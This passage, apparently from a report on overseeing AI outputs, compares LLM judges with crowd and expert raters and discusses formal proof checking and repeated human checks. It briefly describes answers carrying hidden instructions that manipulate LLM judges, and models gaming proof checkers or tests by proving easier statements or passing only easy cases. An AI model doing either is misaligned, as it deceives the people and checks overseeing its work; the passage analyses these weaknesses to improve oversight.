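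*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge with 468 Prolific workers. The benchmark measures whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. The workers rated 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response. The LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed more closely with the workers' average score (alpha = 0.583) than individual workers agreed with the average of the other workers (alpha = 0.320).

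This makes o3 better than a typical worker at predicting the crowd's average, but it does not make o3 more accurate. Individual ratings contain random errors, so a consistent judge can predict the average better than most individuals even if it shares the crowd's biases. Sturgeon and colleagues say the crowd is not a source of correct answers. When they read the cases where people and the model disagreed, they tended to side with the model, but they report no blind comparison or verdicts from outside experts.

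LLM judges agree less with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of answers in their fields. LLM judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Newer models have since replaced those judges, but *JudgmentBench* shows that the problem persists. On an average legal task, GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels had a correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' ranking when both compared answers in pairs, and 0.200 when both used the scoring guide.

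LLM judges match experts more closely on narrower questions. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), an LLM judge's verdicts on whether diagnoses were correct closely matched clinicians', with F1 scores of about 0.87 to 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). Deciding whether two names refer to the same disease takes much less judgement than choosing the better legal advice.

Replacing people with a model also changes which errors the reviewer makes. Dev and colleagues list several known biases of LLM judges, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. A judge may also make the same factual error as the model it is scoring, and so miss it. LLM judges can share errors with each other too, as Kohli's nine did. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, pairs of LLM judges agreed at 0.718 to 0.797, more closely than o3 agreed with people. This may be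 because LLM judges are more consistent than people, or because they share biases.

Dev and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues both tested judges on answers that no model had tailored to them. Judges can do much worse on answers that target them. *SoK* cites a study of LLM judges that used scoring guides, in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated the judge in 56.9% of attempts. Most people would notice an instruction in an essay to award it full marks. Replacing lay raters with an LLM judge may therefore remove some weaknesses that a model could exploit, but it will introduce others.

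### Mechanical checking

In a mechanical check, a computer applies a fixed rule, so nobody has to judge whether the work is convincing. The strictest example is a formally verified proof, whose author writes the claim and the proof in a precise language such as Lean. A small program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how confident the tone or how clear the prose.

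The human reviewer then no longer has to follow the proof, which may be thousands of lines long, but still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list and proves that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement. The statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. A reviewer has to notice that something is missing, which was also difficult for the AI critics in Litvak's test.

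Reading a formal statement also takes some expertise, because a familiar-looking formula may not mean what a lay reader expects. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, since natural numbers cannot be negative.

A model trained against a proof checker cannot earn approval with a persuasive but invalid proof. But if the model also writes the statement to be proved, it can earn approval by choosing one that is easier to prove than what the user wanted. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, because a program could pass the two easiest tests and still be wrong. Someone other than the model should therefore write the statement, or at least check it before seeing the proof.

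Many claims have no formal version, and a person may have to carry out each check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses this case using two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs it incorrectly. Suppose a check passes half of all false claims when the person does it properly, and the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and then always accepts the claim. One check passes a false claim with probability

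0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55

If each check has a 55% chance of passing a false claim and the mistakes are independent, ten different checks will all pass it only about 0.25% of the time (0.55¹⁰). But if 10% of reviewers misunderstand the claim and make the same mistake on every check, at least 10% of reviewers will still accept it after ten checks.
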